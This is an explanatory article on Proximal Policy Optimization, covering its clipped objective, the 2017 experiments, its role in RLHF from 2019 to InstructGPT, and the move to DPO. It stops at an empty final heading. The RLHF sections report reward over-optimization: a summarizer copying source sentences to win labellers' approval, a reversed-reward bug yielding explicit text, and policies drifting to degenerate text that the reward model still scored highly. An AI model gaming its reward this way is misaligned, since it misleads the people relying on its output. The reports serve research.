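# Proximal Policy Optimization (2017) and its role in reinforcement learning from human feedback

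## The 2017 algorithm: what it changed and how it was tested

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. John Schulman, Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov of the AI company OpenAI published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI announced that year that PPO had become its default reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is best known for its use in training language models on human preferences, which began in 2019.

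In PPO, the model under training generates its own data, a second network estimates how good each action was, and a "clipped" objective limits what the model can gain from any one batch. Only the clipped objective was new in 2017, and later methods dropped different parts of the algorithm.

### Policies, advantages and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the situation. For a simulated walking robot, the situation consists of the positions and velocities of its body parts, and the actions are torques at the joints. The policy here is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ so that its actions earn more total reward. Later rewards count slightly less, because each further step into the future multiplies the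 reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, which was 0.99 in the 2017 experiments.

Raw reward is a poor guide to which actions deserve encouragement. A robot in mid-stride will go on collecting reward for a while almost whatever it does next. The useful quantity is the *advantage*, meaning how much better an action turned out than one would expect in that situation. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition:

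$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected total reward when the policy picks the action. The exact value of $V$ is unknown, so a second network, the *value model* or critic, learns to predict it from experience. If the critic predicts a total reward of 10 and the action leads to 12, the estimated advantage is +2.

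Policy gradient methods turn advantages into a direction for changing the weights. The usual estimator is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives, in situation $s_t$, to the action it took at step $t$, $A_t$ is the estimated advantage of that action, and $N$ is the number of steps in the batch. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. Multiplying by the advantage reverses that direction for bad actions and lengthens it for very good or very bad ones. The algorithm averages over the batch and takes a step.

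The estimate is valid only for data from the current policy, and after one step the batch comes from an older one. Taking more steps on the same batch would reduce the need to collect new data, but nothing in the formula shows when the data are out of date. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective behind the estimator, $A_t \log p_t$, rises without limit as the action's probability falls towards zero. The objective's value can't reveal the problem either, because it does not measure performance, as OpenAI's *Extra Material* for its online course Spinning Up points out. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates".

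Small changes in the weights can produce very large changes in behaviour, so "a single bad step can collapse the policy performance", according to OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, another page of the course. In ordinary supervised learning, the next batch would help to repair the error, but here the damaged policy collects the next batch, so the new data may not help.

### TRPO and the complaint against it

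The 2015 answer was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which keeps each new policy inside a *trust region*, a range around the old policy within which an update counts as safe. TRPO measures distance by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. If a policy's probabilities for two actions change from 10% and 90% to 15% and 85%, the KL divergence is about 0.011. That is slightly over the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues set in their robot experiments.

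They started from a theorem. The true performance of a new policy is at least as high as an estimate made from the old policy's data, minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any situation. Raising that lower bound therefore guarantees that performance does not fall, provided the advantages are exact. The catch is the constant, $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, in which $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it comes to 39,600 times that advantage, and a penalty so heavy permits only minute steps. They found smaller penalties hard to choose reliably, and so they replaced the penalty with a hard constraint on the average KL divergence:

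$$\max_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}} \quad \text{with} \quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}) \le \delta$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ give to the recorded action, $\delta$ is the limit, and the bar marks an average over situations. TRPO solves this approximately, using the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that accounts for the curvature of the KL divergence, and then a line search to set the step size.

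TRPO worked, but the 2017 paper calls it "relatively complicated" and says it is incompatible with two common kinds of network. The first kind has built-in noise, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. The second shares weights between the policy and the value model, which is useful for tasks like Atari, where both process the same screen images. Computing time was a weaker objection, since the 2015 paper reported that a TRPO update takes only slightly longer to compute than the gradient itself. The 2017 paper aimed to match TRPO's reliability with plain gradient steps, which every deep learning library already supports.

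### The clipped objective

PPO keeps the fraction from TRPO's objective and gives it a name, the *probability ratio*:

$$r_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

The denominator is the probability under the policy that collected the batch, and it stays fixed while the algorithm works on that batch. The ratio starts at 1. It rises above 1 as the action becomes more likely and drops below 1 as the action becomes less likely. The objective is

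$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(A_t\,r_t,\ A_t\,\text{clip}(r_t,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\right)$$

In this formula $\epsilon$ is the clipping limit, unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's constant. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged, lowers anything higher to 1.2 and raises anything lower to 0.8. The formula then takes the smaller of the two products.

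For example, suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10, and after a few gradient steps the new policy gives it either 0.15 or 0.05. The advantage is either +1 or −1.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes the probability up |
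| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes the probability down |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

A sample's gradient is zero once a good action has become over 20% more likely, or a bad one over 20% less likely, because a further change in the same direction no longer affects the objective. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the sample keeps its full gradient, which pushes the policy back.

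The minimum is there to preserve that pull. With clipping alone, the good action that fell to 0.05 would score a constant 0.8 and the bad action that rose to 0.15 a constant −1.2, so there would be no gradient to correct either mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried the objective without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

The drawback is that a sample's term has no lower bound when the advantage is negative and the ratio is rising. The term falls in proportion to the ratio, which can become very large if the old probability was small. An action whose probability went from 0.001 to 0.5 has a ratio of 500. The update correctly pushes the policy back towards the old one, but a single sample with a ratio that large can outweigh the rest of its batch. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*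 (2019) added a second clip for this case in a large game-playing system whose data came from many different policies. Researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026.

### An incentive, not a limit

Clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving a ratio further outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, but a ratio can still leave that range for other reasons.

Clipping does not always keep the ratios within range. One reason is that all the ratios equal 1 at the start of each batch, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping, and a large enough step carries a ratio past the limit. Another is that all the samples share one set of weights. A sample's ratio can still change after its own gradient has gone to zero, because other samples change the network and optimizers with momentum keep applying gradients from earlier steps. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found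 that the overall gradient would push an already clipped ratio further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The largest ratios in their runs exceeded 4 on every task, compared with a nominal limit of 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of all ratios ended up outside the range.

They also proved that keeping the ratio in range does not bound the KL divergence. The ratio involves only the action the agent took, so the probabilities of all the other actions in that situation can still change freely. If one of them drops to zero, the KL divergence is infinite.

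*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tracked PPO on a simulated humanoid and also found that the largest ratios broke the limit throughout training. With well-tuned settings, however, the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the bound used for TRPO. Programmers still often add a safeguard. The code accompanying *Proximal Policy Optimization*, from OpenAI's Spinning Up, stops taking steps on a batch once the mean KL divergence passes a threshold.

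### The training loop and the KL alternative

A full round of PPO goes as follows. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record situations, actions and rewards. The critic then supplies an advantage for each step. It does so by way of the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. The advantage is the sum of this surprise and all the later ones in the recording, each further step shrunk by another factor of $\gamma\lambda$. The setting $\lambda$, 0.95 in 2017, controls how much the estimate leans on the critic: at 0 only the next reward and the critic's predictions count, and at 1 the rewards actually recorded carry most of the weight.

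With the advantages fixed, the algorithm shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches, and takes a gradient step on each one, repeating this for several passes through the data. Then it discards the data, makes the updated policy the new "old" policy, and starts again. On the robotics tasks, each batch held 2,048 steps and each minibatch held 64. Ten passes therefore gave 320 gradient steps, where a standard policy gradient method would take one. Atari used fewer, with 12 gradient steps for every 1,024 steps of play. The critic trains alongside the policy by minimizing its squared error against the observed returns. If the two share weights, the algorithm adds their losses together, and it can include a small bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring.

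The 2017 paper also offers a version without clipping. It subtracts a KL penalty from the objective, as TRPO's theory suggests, and adjusts the size of the penalty along the way:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,r_t \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

After each round, the algorithm measures the KL divergence. If it is less than two-thirds of the target, the penalty is too strict and the algorithm halves $\beta$. If it is more than one and a half times the target, the algorithm doubles $\beta$. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from its previous version, a few hundred gradient steps earlier.

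### The 2017 experiments

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* first compares ways to limit how much each update changes the policy. Each method trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks for a million steps each, with three random seeds per task. Scores were rescaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, and each number below is an average over 21 runs.

| Restraint on the update | Average score |
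| --- | --- |
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four sizes | 0.72 |

The algorithm plainly needs some limit on its policy updates if it reuses data this heavily, although a single task, the running "half cheetah", was responsible for pulling the unrestricted version's score below zero. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is much weaker. The best clipped setting scored only 0.08 higher than the best KL setting, which is less than the 0.12 gap between clipping at 0.2 and at 0.3, and the table of results gives no error bars.

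With the limit at 0.2, PPO then beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the same tasks. The researchers had also tuned the other methods, but they had chosen 0.2 because it worked best on these same tasks. As a demonstration, they also trained a 3D humanoid to run towards moving targets and to get up off the ground while cubes hit it, but they didn't compare PPO with other methods there.

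The Atari results were more mixed. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO on 49 games with A2C, a standard policy gradient method with a critic, and ACER, a more elaborate method that stores old experience and reuses it with corrections. The paper averaged the results of three runs per game.

| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games won on average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
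| Games won on reward in the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO beat ACER on average reward over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learners. By the end of training, ACER was ahead on more games, so anyone who cared only about the final score had reason to choose it. Some of its leads were wide, such as about 37,800 points to 2,900 on Gopher, but PPO also had large wins, such as 9,929 to 50 on Kangaroo. Schulman and colleagues claim only that PPO performed similarly to ACER while being much simpler, and the counts of games won support that.

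### How much of the gain came from clipping?

Three years later, Engstrom and colleagues found a bigger problem with the comparison to TRPO. OpenAI's published PPO code had nine features that the paper omitted or barely mentioned and that the TRPO baseline lacked. Among other things, the code rescaled rewards by a running standard deviation, normalized the agent's observations, lowered the learning rate over time and initialized the networks in a particular way. These features have little to do with clipping, and most would work equally well in TRPO.

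"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" (2020) tests the effect of PPO's extra implementation features separately from the effect of the algorithm itself. It compares PPO and TRPO, each with and without those features, on three robotics tasks, using at least 80 trained agents for each reported number. It also tests a version of PPO that has the features but no clipping.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
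| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, standard code | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra features | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with extra features, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO on Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid came from extra features in the code around the algorithm. Standard PPO, which includes these features, beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without them, PPO loses its lead on Walker2d and keeps about a fifth of it on Hopper and two-fifths on Humanoid. When TRPO has the features too, PPO is ahead by 242 points on Walker2d, roughly level on Hopper and well behind on Humanoid.

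The evidence that clipping itself is unnecessary is weaker. PPO without clipping matched standard PPO on Humanoid but did clearly worse on Walker2d. Tuning also favored the version without clipping, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extra features for it and for the improved TRPO, but used OpenAI's defaults for standard PPO.

Other experiments suggest that PPO's objective does matter. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's code throughout, and training failed on all their tasks when they removed the clip or loosened it to 0.6. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google trained more than 250,000 agents on five robotics tasks while varying over 50 design choices. PPO's objective outperformed five alternatives on four of the five tasks, and the plain policy gradient was among the worst on all of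 them, probably because it cannot handle several passes over the same data. They did not include TRPO in the comparison, and the settings they held fixed were close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO. The study also supports the point about code, since starting the policy network with smaller weights in its last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66%.

A difference in learning rates may explain how these findings fit together. Engstrom and colleagues' hyperparameter search gave the unclipped PPO a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower than the clipped version's. Smaller steps also keep a policy close to its predecessor, so the lower learning rate probably restrained the unclipped version even though its objective did not.

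## PPO in training from human feedback, 2019 to 2022

A formula can reward a simulated robot for the distance it has run, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons how to score responses. Researchers first used this approach on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2019 a team at OpenAI combined it with PPO to train a language model.

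### Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019, and samples one. The model is therefore already a policy, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Each new token is added to the text to form the next situation, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token.

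The reward model scores only the finished response. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Its training data are comparisons because, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noted from early experiments, people struggle to give consistent absolute ratings. They asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs, which became the standard form:

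$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l is the other response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss drops to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers shift the scores so that human-written responses average zero.

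### Two different restraints

PPO could now maximize the score directly, but the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it saw in training. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of the whole response under the current policy $\pi$ with its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of its logarithm over responses from the current policy is the KL divergence between the two models. Suppose a response scores 1.0, the log-ratio is 10 and the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.02. The penalty is then 0.2 and the reward is 0.8. A log-ratio of 10 means the response is about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model,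 but in a response of 50 tokens this takes an average rise of only about 22% in the probability of each token.

Readers often confuse this penalty with clipping. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, and the comparison starts afresh with every batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten successive batches ends up six times as likely, and its ratio never passes PPO's usual limit. The KL penalty measures the total drift, because the reference model never changes. It also forms part of the reward, so it changes which policy is best, whereas clipping affects only the size of the steps on the way there. (The optional KL penalty of 2017 measured distance from the previous policy instead.)

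Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive text without the KL penalty that keeps it close to the reference model, and it produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". In another run, which took place while the researchers slept, a bug reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language working. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

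### From one score to an advantage for every token

PPO needs an advantage for each token, but the reward model scores only the finished response. Giving every token the same credit would reward the weak sentences in a good response as much as the strong ones. The value model helps by predicting the final score after each token. If the prediction rises, that token probably improved the response.

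PPO combines these predictions by the same rule as in 2017, *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The $\delta$ terms are the one-step surprises. For text, the discount $\gamma$ is normally 1, since a response is no better for being short.

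In a simple example without the KL penalty, a response has three tokens and a final reward of 0.8. The value model predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.4 before the second and 0.5 before the third. The surprises are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, then 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The advantages are calculated backwards from the last token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the third token's advantage is 0.3, the second's is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.385, and the first's is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.385, or about 0.57.

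| Token | Prediction before it | Surprise | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because each token gets credit or blame for everything that came after it. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is much less noisy, but any error in the value model directly affects the policy. A setting of 0.95 is close to 1 in its effect over three tokens, but in a 48-token summary the last surprise enters the first token's advantage at only 9% of its size, so early tokens depend heavily on the value model's predictions.

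The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so in practice each token receives its own small KL penalty. The reward model's score is added at the last token.

### 2019 and 2020: style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model generated two million responses during training, and PPO made four passes over each batch. Runs with the same penalty coefficient sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so for some tasks the researchers adjusted the coefficient during training, raising it by up to 2% at a time if the divergence was above a target and lowering it if the divergence was below.

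One task was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

Summarization went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. They had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are easy to check. The copying came from the reward that PPO was optimizing, so a better optimizer would not have helped.

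Stiennon and colleagues worked to improve the quality of the labels. They trained labellers closely, monitored how often they agreed with the researchers, and collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously. They also separated the value model from the policy. In the 2019 system the two shared a network, and updates to the value function could damage the language model early in training. Separate networks achieved clearly higher rewards but used more memory. The separation also allowed the value model to start as a copy of the reward model.

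Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over supervised training. The comparison also favours human feedback because the researchers spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparing summaries, and could not afford to test what the same effort would have achieved if the labellers had written good summaries for the model to imitate.

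The same experiments showed that optimizing a policy too strongly for the reward model's score made its summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers' ratings rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Their main models ended at a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the reference model. A policy with a divergence of 250 produced a summary of a post about a broken fridge that included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Its summaries of unrelated posts used nearly the same phrases.

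### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Training began from GPT-3 and had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
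2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Nine responses yield 36 pairs.
3. PPO trained the model from the first stage against the reward model, using 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

In the third stage the model generated 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, in 500 batches of 512. PPO split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 and trained on each minibatch once before discarding it. The clipping limit was 0.2, as in the 2017 paper.

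| Setting | 2019, GPT-2 | 2020, summaries | 2022, InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest policy (parameters) | 774 million | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Responses generated | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| KL coefficient | 0.03 or 0.1, or adjusted | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Value model | shares the policy's network | separate, same size | separate, 6 billion |

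With a single pass over each batch, clipping had much less opportunity to take effect than in 2017. On the first minibatch, the policy is still the one that generated the data, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the update is an ordinary policy gradient step. By the eighth, the policy is only seven small updates away from the one that generated the data, compared with up to 319 on the robotics tasks of 2017. Ouyang and colleagues did not report a run without clipping, so the InstructGPT results don't show whether clipping still mattered.

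The reward and value models had 6 billion parameters each, even when the policy had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict preferences slightly better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. It would also have needed far more compute to run. In preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally good policies.

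The third stage had a side effect: scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding ordinary pretraining to the objective, in a variant they called PPO-ptx:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

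The last term rewards the model for assigning high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. PPO-ptx reduced the performance drops on every affected benchmark, although it still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the KL penalty instead cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores. This is likely because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

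Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

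Some of this gain came from the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the contractors, which is the fairer measure of the later stages. This figure reflects the combined effect of the reward model and PPO, because the paper did not compare PPO with another way of using the same reward model.

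Ouyang and colleagues stated that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of a specific group, mainly their labellers and themselves, and not "human values" in any broader sense. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and the prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This shows that the model had not just adapted to a few individuals, although the second group was hired through the same companies.

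### How far can PPO push a reward model?

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive, because every point on the curve needs thousands of new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used PPO to maximize a smaller model's score and measured how the gold model scored the resulting outputs.

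The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so a policy could travel further before it got worse. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance. The same formula later fitted Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

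The KL penalty was standard practice, but its strength did not affect the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, so it worked like ending the training early. It also let the policy reach a higher score from the small reward model at the same distance, but none of that gain was real improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, though they warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

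PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift from the starting model, and it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did. Gao and colleagues said they did not know why. The limit and the penalty have different purposes, but in a well-tuned run the limit can also help keep the model close to the starting model.

They also compared PPO with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO moved much further from the starting model for the same gain. When they matched the methods by the small reward model's score instead, the two curves looked similar and PPO's peaked somewhat higher, which is modest evidence for PPO as an optimizer. Best-of-n requires no policy training, but it must generate several responses every time someone uses the model.

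### Adoption and the cost of four models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described its training as the InstructGPT method with small changes in data collection. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with making that release such a success. Anthropic had already used PPO to train the assistant it described in April 2022, and had periodically retrained the reward model on new comparisons. Meta used PPO for the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023, after earlier rounds that trained the model only to imitate its own highest-scoring responses.

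All of these companies could afford an expensive procedure. PPO with a learned reward involves four networks:

- the policy, which generates the responses and learns from them
- the reference model, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty
- the reward model, which scores each finished response
- the value model, which predicts the reward at every token and also learns

Networks in training take up far more memory than frozen ones. A frozen network at 16-bit precision needs 2 bytes per parameter. Training one with the common Adam optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages. The largest InstructGPT model would therefore need about 2,800 gigabytes for the policy, 350 for the reference model, 12 for the reward model and 96 for the value model, not counting the working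 memory for the text. If the reward and value models had matched the policy's 175 billion parameters, the total would have nearly doubled, from about 3,260 gigabytes to 6,300, with the value model accounting for most of the increase.

The PPO stage of the largest InstructGPT model took about 12 times as much computation as the imitation stage, but under 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. Computing time was therefore a smaller obstacle for a company that had already paid for pretraining. For others it was a serious expense. Reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer, for example, had taken about 320 GPU-days.

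## DPO and the attempt to do without reinforcement learning, 2023 onward

Running four networks takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers asked whether training on preferences needed reinforcement learning at all. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods from 2023 that train a language model directly on ranked responses. The most popular was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, and it learns from them with a classification loss much like the one used to train a reward model.

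### From the reward to the loss

The derivation starts from the goal that PPO already had in RLHF, which is a high average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the policy can be any probability distribution, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

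The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of all these products, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0, then the best policy produces the better response 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$.

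Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{235}$ responses of exactly 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome last term depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model, only the policy under training and the reference model:

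$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

Here $h_w$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response, and $h_l$ is that of the other response.

In an example pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The other response has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. This margin gives a probability of 0.62 that a labeller prefers the first response, and a loss of 0.47.

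Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ordering, here 0.38, so pairs that the model already confidently ranks correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO drops all three parts of PPO (sampling from the current model, the value model and the clipped objective) as well as the separate reward model. It keeps the preference data and the reference model. For a policy of 175 billion parameters, the policy and reference model together take up about 3,150 gigabytes by the same arithmetic as before. That is half of what PPO needs if all four networks are the same size, but only slightly less than PPO needs with InstructGPT's small reward and value models. DPO also saves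 time because it doesn't generate text during training, which is slow.

### The first comparisons with PPO

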